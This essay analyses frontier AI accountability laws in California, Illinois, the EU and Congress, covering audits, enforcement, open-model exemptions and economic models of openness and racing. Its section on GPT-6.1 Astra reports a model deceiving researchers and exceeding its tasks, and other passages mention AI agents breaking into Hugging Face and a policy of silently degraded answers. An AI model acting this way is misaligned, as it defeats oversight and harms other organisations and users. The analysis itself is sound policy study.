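An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays the auditor. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system over two years and published the results in 2013. They assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

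Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The more accurate reports led the audited factories to reduce their pollution.

When the Illinois audits start in 2028, each developer will choose and pay its auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because an AI auditor has to judge whether a company followed a loosely worded plan rather than read a number from an instrument. Few organisations can do this work.

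*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, suggests that the government might do better to assess models itself. Because there are only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry. Khan also recommends that developers file an unredacted copy of each report with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions. Officials could then read the evidence about Anthropic that METR could not publish.

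### Enforcement so far

California has no routine way to find out whether developers comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protections. These now mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify.

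The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless announced a formal investigation in August 2026 into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His department served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He has also said that his team is looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). SB 53 is one of several California laws that could apply. Because the agents broke into another company, OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret, so the case is little evidence of whether the state could discover a violation that stayed inside a developer.

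The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California's training-data law, AB 2013, is even weaker. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear way to enforce it and expects the state to resort to its general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

All of these laws need officials who understand the technology. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the draft Great American AI Act that without federal staff to enforce it, "it's just words on paper". OpenAI's proposal would make the problem worse, because CAISI would evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block it. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so understaffing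 would lead to models being released without evaluation.

The few people with the right expertise also move between regulators and developers. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project, now works for OpenAI. Such moves can give regulators knowledge they badly need, but they also make officials more likely to see problems as the industry does.

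### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of the company's safety standards, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* described the internal tests, and Reuters and others relayed its account. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in those tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The model had been due to launch in October and was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

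The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable launch because of its own tests. It's much less clear that the law influenced it. SB 53 doesn't prohibit companies from selling a deceptive model. California could penalise OpenAI for breaking its own framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company of its size. OpenAI had stronger reasons to hold back. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and California was already investigating what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face.

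OpenAI also set the standard and ran the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a stricter company would have held back earlier models too. A company's staff can still use a model it decides not to sell, so METR recorded when each of Anthropic's models became available to most employees as well as when it became available to the public. By its launch date, a model may already have helped build the next one.

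### What the state laws have added

The state laws made several existing practices compulsory. Many large developers already had safety frameworks and published system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, notes that a system card can satisfy SB 53's requirement to publish a transparency report.

| Practice | Without the laws | What the laws add |
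|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Many large developers had one | Penalties for breaking it |
| Report at launch | Many published system cards | A duty to publish |
| Risks from internal use | Disclosed if the company chose | Confidential summaries for a state agency |
| Serious incidents | Disclosed if the company chose | Reports to the state by a deadline |
| Outside review | Optional | A yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
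| Holding back a model that fails tests | Optional | Nothing, unless the company's framework promises it |

METR's reviews and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra belong in the middle column. The laws add most where the reports are confidential, so their effect is hard for anyone outside government to measure.

Requiring companies to do what they already do still has some value, because they don't reliably keep voluntary promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the edition before the 2026 report, cites a study of earlier commitments which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights. A legal duty also makes it harder for a company to abandon its framework when competition intensifies.

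### What compliance costs

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. The figure comes from a 2021 study by Moritz Laurer and colleagues, before the Act had any rules for frontier models. It was a maximum for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, at companies with none of the required practices in place. It is therefore of almost no use for estimating what SB 53 costs OpenAI.

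Compliance might cost a large developer roughly $10 million a year, assuming it needs 25 specialists at $300,000 each to maintain its framework, document its tests and prepare its reports, and pays another $2.5 million to auditors and lawyers. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and about 2% for one just above the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

The inputs are guesses, but if the cost is mostly fixed, it will weigh about 100 times as heavily on the smaller of these two companies, whatever the exact amount. Still, a 2% cost is unlikely to determine whether that company survives. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million, ten times the assumed yearly cost of compliance.

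*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, noted that a threshold based on the cost of computation could address concerns about competition by limiting regulation to well-funded developers. The states' revenue test serves the same purpose more directly by exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties.

Some companies stay small to keep an exemption. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. An AI developer would be unlikely to turn away customers to save 2% of its revenue, but it might keep a training run slightly below 10²⁶ operations if that barely reduced performance.

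### Two studies of the GDPR

Critics' best evidence that compliance duties favour large companies comes from the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied to businesses of nearly every size since May 2018.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, use of these vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than the largest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, measured by the sum of the squares of vendors' market shares. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched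 most closely.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that in the long run app use and the benefit to consumers would both be about a third lower than without the GDPR, leaving aside any value people place on privacy.

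The app figures depend heavily on comparing the store before and after May 2018. Anything else that changed at the time, such as Google removing poor-quality apps, could account for some of the exits.

These numbers don't apply to the frontier laws. The GDPR imposed its duties on individual app makers as well as on Google, and a few days of legal advice may cost an individual more than their app will ever earn. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from large developers.

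The vendor study suggests, though, that exempting small firms from a duty may not stop customers from avoiding them. A website shares responsibility for how its vendors handle visitors' data, so it had a reason to prefer well-known vendors regardless of what small ones spent on compliance. The same could happen with AI if, for example, the online shop's insurer insisted on an audited model. The shop would then have to avoid a small developer that the law had exempted from audits. A state could reduce this problem by offering small developers a cheap voluntary audit.

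American accounting law provides a closer comparison, because it also used a size threshold. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment, but companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares could delay complying. In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of this threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had hoped, but the costs lowered the market value of small companies. Audits of internal controls can evidently change how companies behave, and exempting small companies can spare them a burden.

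### Whether the frontier laws protect incumbents

Critics fear that large developers will shape the rules and that each new rule will make it more expensive to enter the market. They have some evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and other state laws. According to Mowshowitz, the company also shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Requirements have grown from state to state. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California did, and Illinois added a compulsory audit.

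Khan warns that audits and tests before release could become a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. From the New World's *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation* objects more broadly to a US government report that proposed duties at every stage of AI development, arguing that such duties would impose fixed costs even on start-ups that only adapt someone else's model. This is a good argument against regulating everyone, but the state frontier laws largely do not apply to those start-ups.

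Defenders of the laws answer that a revenue threshold puts the cost on incumbents. The laws affect very few companies. Fewer than ten developers worldwide seemed to have trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations by early 2025, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, and the state laws start at a level more than six times as high. Amodei adds that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when regulation was politically unpopular. A critic could reply that an incumbent may welcome a cost that would be harder for its next challenger to bear. On the rough figures above, the burden would be heavier for the challenger, but not heavy enough to keep it out of the market.

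The defenders' answer will weaken if the thresholds stay the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. As the industry grows, more companies will also pass $500 million in revenue, including some that are far behind the leaders. Legislators could prevent this by tying the revenue threshold to the size of the largest developers.

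Compulsory testing before release, which OpenAI's proposal includes but the state laws don't, gives more reason to fear entrenchment. An incumbent can keep selling its older models while it waits for approval, but a start-up waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell.

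## How accountability laws treat open models

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer carry out many of the duties that accountability laws impose. The EU excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for the most powerful models. California treats open and closed models alike and mostly requires things a developer can do before release. The Trump administration has left American open models out of its safety testing.

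### Duties that depend on control

Suppose the fictional developer Corvane had published its new model's weights instead of losing them to thieves. A criminal could then retrain a copy on rented chips and use it to attack a hospital, and Corvane might first learn of the attack from the news.

| Duty | Closed model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Before and after release | Later tests can only warn people |
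| Publish a safety framework and a report | Possible | Possible |
| Protect the weights from theft | For as long as the model is valuable | Pointless |
| Monitor use | Through its own logs | Only for customers it hosts itself |
| Report serious incidents | Often finds them itself | Depends on outsiders telling it |
| Correct or withdraw the model | For every customer at once | Only on its own service |

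Lawmakers can require a lot of the developer of an open model before release, but very little afterwards. Testing before release also matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because it is the last chance to stop a dangerous model.

### The paperwork that the EU waives

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the company that develops the model and supplies it in the EU, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will enforce these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as supplying it, and the provider is the developer that uploads it, not the company that runs the repository.

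As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The open-source exemption is available to models between these two thresholds.

| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
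|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Waived | Applies |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Waived | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Waived | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Not required | Applies |

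The Commission justifies the waiver by saying that open models help research and innovation, and that a developer has already been quite transparent if it publishes its model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. But weights don't show which books or websites the developer used for training, or whether it respected copyright owners' opt-outs. Open developers therefore still have both duties that concern training data.

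The waiver saves less work than it seems to. To qualify, a developer must publish what the model can take in and produce, its abilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. Without the waiver, it would have had to give much of this information to its business customers anyway. The waiver also makes it harder for the Commission to contact foreign developers, because those that qualify don't need a representative in the EU.

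### Licences and payment

A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. According to the Commission, disqualifying terms include those that restrict the model to research or non-commercial use, ban redistribution, or require companies with more than a set number of users to get extra permission.

Meta's Llama licence has a limit of the last kind, so Meta doesn't qualify for the waiver even for the smallest version of Llama 3.1. Almost anyone can download that model, which has 8 billion weights, and training it took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, well below the threshold for systemic risk.

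Developers can keep some safety conditions. They may verify users' identities before a download, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. The EU is more lenient here than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

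The EU is stricter about money. According to the European Commission, a developer loses the exemption if it:

- lets academics use the model free but charges businesses;
- makes users buy support or maintenance to get access;
- offers the model only on its own site and charges for access or shows advertisements there;
- collects personal data as a condition of access, except strictly for security.

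A company can keep the exemption for a basic model it gives away while selling optional support, extra tools and premium versions with advanced features. It can therefore use the free model to attract customers for a better one.

DeepSeek R1 would probably qualify for the exemption, because its licence allows commercial use and modification and its training compute was well below the systemic-risk threshold. It would lose the exemption if the Commission individually designated it as a systemic-risk model.

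### No exemption for systemic risk

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of models that pose systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the models' safety and security, whether or not the models are open source.

The waiver applies to documentation because a developer that publishes its weights already gives outsiders much of the information that a documentation duty would produce. A risk assessment is still needed, since publishing the weights does nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

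The Code of Practice takes some account of open release, since its duty to secure a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them. The Commission's power to order a recall fits open models less well, because a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission's best opportunity to act is before release, when it can ask for information about the model. But the Act doesn't make developers wait for approval, so the Commission would have to act quickly.

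### When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible

The Act also doesn't specify when a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission considers the business a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

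A third of DeepSeek R1's training compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose the online shop fine-tunes R1 on 10 million tokens of its conversations with customers. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 37 billion × 10 million, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about 1/500,000 of the limit. A business that can't find or estimate the original model's training compute can instead use a third of the threshold for the type of model it modified. That limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other.

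A company that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes the new one does too. The company then has to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic risk.

The one-third test protects ordinary businesses, and the European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet it. But computation is a poor measure of the danger a modification adds. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge with about 300 million tokens of text. Training R1 on that many tokens would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. Someone could therefore remove the safeguards from a powerful model and republish it without meeting the test. The one-third figure is only a guide, so the Commission could still argue that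 the change significantly affected systemic risk.

Responsibility for small modifications therefore falls mostly on the original developer. The Commission defends the cut-off partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effect of smaller ones, so a developer that plans to publish a powerful model should test retrained versions first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

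If the online shop fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's machines, the developer keeps the weights, and the Commission may treat the developer as having modified the model. If a developer clearly forbids anyone to use its model in the EU and the shop builds the model into a product there anyway, the shop becomes the provider.

Ball's draft statute for the United States would go much further and treat anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as its developer. A few hours of fine-tuning could then give the shop duties meant for the company that trained the model.

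### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 showed how hard it is to hold a developer responsible for other people's copies. The 2024 bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It required developers to be able to shut these models down and to take reasonable care to prevent the models or their derivatives, including copies retrained by other people, from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

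Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies held by other people. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. They also shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The operations figure is 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the fraction the EU later chose.

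These changes did not solve the main problem. The original developer would still have been responsible if someone else spent a few thousand dollars to remove a model's safeguards. If a developer couldn't make its safeguards survive retraining, the safest way to show reasonable care would have been not to publish the weights. Meta and several prominent researchers opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who argued that it would harm open-source development.

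Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He gave a different reason, that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, for advice on what to do instead, and their report shaped SB 53.

SB 53 has no exemption for open models, but it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down or to take care over derivatives, which open developers could not do. Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to others for use or modification, so the developer must publish a transparency report. In its safety framework, the developer has to address security only for weights it hasn't released. Someone who fine-tunes a published model has no duties as a frontier developer unless they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

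Oddly, whether a company must report an injury can depend on whether it published the model's weights. When thieves stole Corvane's model and used it to injure a patient, Corvane had to report the incident because someone had gained unauthorised access to the weights. If Corvane had published the weights, the criminals would have had permission to download them. The same injury would then probably not be reportable, because it is far below the level of a catastrophe, unless a court decided that breaking the licence made the criminals' changes to the model unauthorised.

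### Federal bills

The draft Great American AI Act took the same approach. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that depend on a developer's size and mentions no exemption for open weights. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, set a minimum of $50 million in revenue for even the basic duties on frontier developers. A company that gives its models away may earn little from them, so an open laboratory funded by investors could have escaped all these duties, even though nobody can undo its releases.

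The draft also defined an AI model as a set of weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act*. Under a literal reading, any retraining produces a new model because it changes the weights. The draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce decide which modifications were substantial.

The definition could also have blurred the draft's line between rules on developing models, which states could not have enforced, and rules on distributing AI products. If a state had banned developers from publishing certain weights, a court would have had to decide whether the ban regulated development or distribution.

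The later FRONTIER Act also seems to cover open release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, deploying a model includes making it available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce, and uploading a model to a public repository would appear to qualify.

Senators have discussed a bill closer to SB 1047. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not yet published any text.

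The power to block a release would suit open models well, because it applies while the developer still controls the model. The duty of care could revive the argument over SB 1047 if it covers what other people do to a model after release.

### The White House review

The U.S. government's existing pre-release review does not cover American open models. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary testing, but on 4 August officials told leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) cites people familiar with the framework who said it applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. They expected it to affect mainly OpenAI,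 Anthropic and Google.

The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check how it defines an open model or state-of-the-art abilities. Ramkumar adds that companies and officials might interpret "state-of-the-art abilities" differently.

The exemption probably does little harm for now. The best American open model was about six months behind the leading closed models in December, so the government may already have tested closed models with similar abilities. The administration also wants to avoid slowing innovation, and Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

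Even so, the exemption depends on how a company releases its model, regardless of what the model can do. If an American company planned to publish a model with leading hacking skills, the government would not test it, although testing could prevent an irreversible release. A closed model with the same skills would go through the review, even though its developer could fix or withdraw it later. The EU's rule makes more sense because it exempts open developers only when their models are less powerful.

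### A model of the exemption

Exempting open models from duties that apply to closed ones gives developers a financial reason to open theirs. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study this incentive mathematically in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their analysis, a developer chooses its model's openness, ω, from nearly 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The model counts as open source if ω is at least θ, the regulator's threshold. Otherwise, the developer pays p, the cost of the duties.

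A specialist, such as a company that adapts models for online shops, then improves the model's performance from α₀ to α₁. The two share the revenue, which equals α₁. The developer's share would be δ if the model were fully closed, and it falls as the model becomes more open. In return, the developer gains reputation, measured by ε. The cost of running the model is c per unit of performance. The payoffs are:

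- Developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p applies only if ω is below θ
- Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)² / ω − cα₁ω

The developer's costs are preparing the model for release, running it, and complying with the duties. The specialist pays to improve the model, which is cheaper when the model is more open, and takes over more of the running costs. Its best choice is

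α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

In one example, a model has a starting performance of 0.2, a fixed revenue share of 0.5, a reputation gain of 0.3, a running cost of 0.1 and a compliance cost of 0.06. If the openness threshold is 0.5 and the developer opens the model exactly to that level, the specialist raises performance to 0.375. The developer then gets a combined 0.15 in revenue and reputation and spends 0.1 on release and about 0.019 on running the model, for a net gain of about 0.031.

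| Developer's choice | Final performance | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay nearly closed and pay p | 0.20 | Just under 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Open to 0.5 and avoid p | 0.375 | 0.031 | 0.20 |
| Open to 0.8 and avoid p | 0.528 | 0.009 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the developer opens its model, and both companies do better than if the developer had kept it closed and paid. With a threshold of 0.8, opening the model earns the developer only 0.009, so it keeps the model nearly closed and pays. The developer switches at a threshold of about 0.65, so a stricter definition of open source can lead to less openness.

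Without regulation, the developer would earn almost 0.08 by staying nearly closed. Its payoff falls steadily as it opens up, so it never opens further than it has to. A compliance cost above about 0.071 would make it accept a threshold of 0.8, but no compliance cost would make it open fully, because it would then lose money. If staying closed became unprofitable too, it would withdraw the model.

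The exemption is also less effective for stronger models. If the starting performance were 1 instead of 0.2 and nothing else changed, the developer would earn about 0.34 by staying nearly closed and paying the penalty, but would lose about 0.09 by raising openness to 0.5. Qiu and colleagues likewise find that developers of strong models tend to keep them closed, and they suggest scaling the penalty to a model's performance.

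In the full analysis, the two companies bargain over δ instead of taking it as fixed. For some weak models, regulation then leaves both companies better off than no regulation. In one case, it raises the developer's payoff from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission from both payoffs is harm to other people, such as an attack on a hospital by a criminal using a published model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider safety, but their calculation treats openness as generally good.

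With a threshold of 0.5, opening the model raises the two companies' combined payoff by about 0.11 compared with staying closed and paying. If opening it also raised the expected harm to outsiders by more than 0.11, the exemption would make society worse off while both companies gained. This is a good reason to withhold the exemption from the most dangerous models, as the EU does.

The calculation also leaves out any benefit from what p pays for. Avoiding p is a gain for everyone if the money would go to useless forms, but if it would go to tests that find dangerous abilities, an exemption saves the developer money by giving up those tests. The EU mostly avoids this mistake because it waives documentation but still requires testing of powerful models.

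Qiu and colleagues also leave out competition between developers, including the kind that produces the openness trap, and they treat openness as a single number. But a developer can publish its weights and hide its data, or the reverse, and these choices help different people.

### Whether the exemption produces openness

The EU's exemption works poorly as an openness mandate because the savings are too small to persuade many companies to open their models. Suppose the waived paperwork would occupy one specialist for a year, at a cost of $300,000. A company that earned $20 million a year from selling access to a model would save 1.5% of that revenue by qualifying. But to qualify, it would have to let everyone, including rival hosting companies, use the model for free.

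The exemption is more useful to developers that already want to publish, such as universities, public projects and companies that make their money from chips or hosting. Some of them might drop a restrictive licence clause to qualify. Developers of the most powerful models can't qualify, so the exemption gives them no reason to open those models.

The American exemption from federal testing has a similar limit. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI postponed its latest models while officials finished the framework, so avoiding the review could save a company a costly delay. But OpenAI would lose far more by releasing a leading model openly than by delaying it.

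The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes protecting leading developers from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. This would be a stronger incentive than the EU's, because the developers are already asking Congress for that protection. The evaluation would also address the harm that Qiu and colleagues leave out.

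A company can't get the EU's open-source exemption if it bans commercial use of its model or withholds the weights, even if it advertises the model as open source. But it can qualify without disclosing its training code or data, beyond the data summary that every provider must publish. If developers open their models only as far as the law requires, most that seek the exemption will release only the weights and the required documentation. Outsiders will be able to use and adapt those models, but not rebuild them or fully check how the developer made them.

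Singapore's governance framework, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, expects an open-source model to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it from scratch. The EU could add that condition to its exemption. This would make the open-source label more meaningful, but many developers would probably forgo the exemption and complete the paperwork instead.

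## Spreading AI power or concentrating it under oversight

People who disagree about openness mandates and accountability duties often disagree about who should hold powerful AI. Some mainly fear that a few companies or governments will gain decisive power, while others mainly fear that many people will have dangerous tools and nobody will be able to supervise them. Openness spreads AI capability more widely, but accountability duties are easiest to enforce when only a few developers have that capability.

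### The two arguments

| Premise about | Case for spreading power | Case for concentrating it under oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | It gives whoever controls it great economic, political or military power | It lets a small group cause mass casualties |
| What happens without intervention | Control stays with a few organisations | Dangerous models reach people who will misuse them |
| Who can be restrained | Laws and courts can't restrain those few | Regulators can supervise a few developers, but not everyone with a copy |
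| Whether the remedy works | Many holders of comparable AI keep one another in check | Officials supervise competently and don't abuse their position |
| What matters most | Domination is worse than widespread misuse | Catastrophe is worse than dependence on a few |

Only the last row is mainly a value judgment. The other premises are empirical, though several concern AI that doesn't exist yet.

The evidence on whether control will stay with a few organisations is mixed. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about three months in general ability, which is evidence against a monopoly. But Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, points out in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new frontier model can cost billions of dollars, and that universities have almost no access to the leading systems built on their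 own research. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If AI doubles the pace of research at the leading companies, a competitor three months behind will be about twice as far behind in ability as before.

Konwinski's main evidence that the leading companies lack restraint is an Anthropic policy under which its models could silently give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make. The reversal shows that criticism can change a company's policy, but only when people know about the policy.

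For the other side, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the most powerful AI may soon look like "weaponizable nuclear materials". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes this passage and objects that his fears conveniently hurt his competitors. That is a reason to check his claims, but not evidence that they are false. If the comparison is right, it counts against publishing model weights. It also counts against letting a private company hold them on its own terms, since governments license and inspect the businesses that handle nuclear material.

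The case for concentrating AI power is weakest where it assumes that officials will supervise competently. American states still rely largely on standards that developers write for themselves, and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. The case for spreading power has a similar weakness, because a published model is most useful to whoever has the most chips.

A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that only decentralisation can reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that decentralisation should be a policy goal comparable to antitrust enforcement. The first claim is too strong, because a government can also limit a powerful company by taxing it, restricting what it may do, or building a public competitor.

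### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is the best-known attempt to weigh these concerns. Bostrom separated the technical problem of getting an AI to do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness may help with the political problem by making it harder for one group to monopolise the technology, but it can make the technical problem harder to solve in time.

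His reasoning depends on the size of the leader's advantage. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its competitors close the gap to one month, it will lose the race by spending those six months. Greater openness could therefore leave no developer able to win while using a safety method that causes delay.

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run, but that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities was more likely to intensify competition when advanced AI arrived. Chatham House cites his view that openness would probably be beneficial in the short and medium term, but omits this warning about the long term.

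By this reasoning, requiring developers to publish safety methods is safer than requiring them to publish weights. The same reasoning also gives some support to Anthropic's decision to redact details of how AI was speeding up its research.

### A model of racing

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the concern about competition into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking less care. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

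A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0 to 1. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know when they choose. If each team does the best it can given the others' choices, its safety level, which can't exceed 1, is:

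- Nobody knows any team's ability, including their own: s = μ / (ne)
- Each team knows only its own ability: s = c / [1 + e(n − 1)]
- Everyone knows every team's ability: the winner chooses s = Δ / e

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in ability over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly its payoff from winning. Its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake unless s exceeds Δ / e, so Δ / e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

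The table applies these formulas to a few cases and averages the risk of disaster over the teams' possible abilities.

| Teams | e | μ | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

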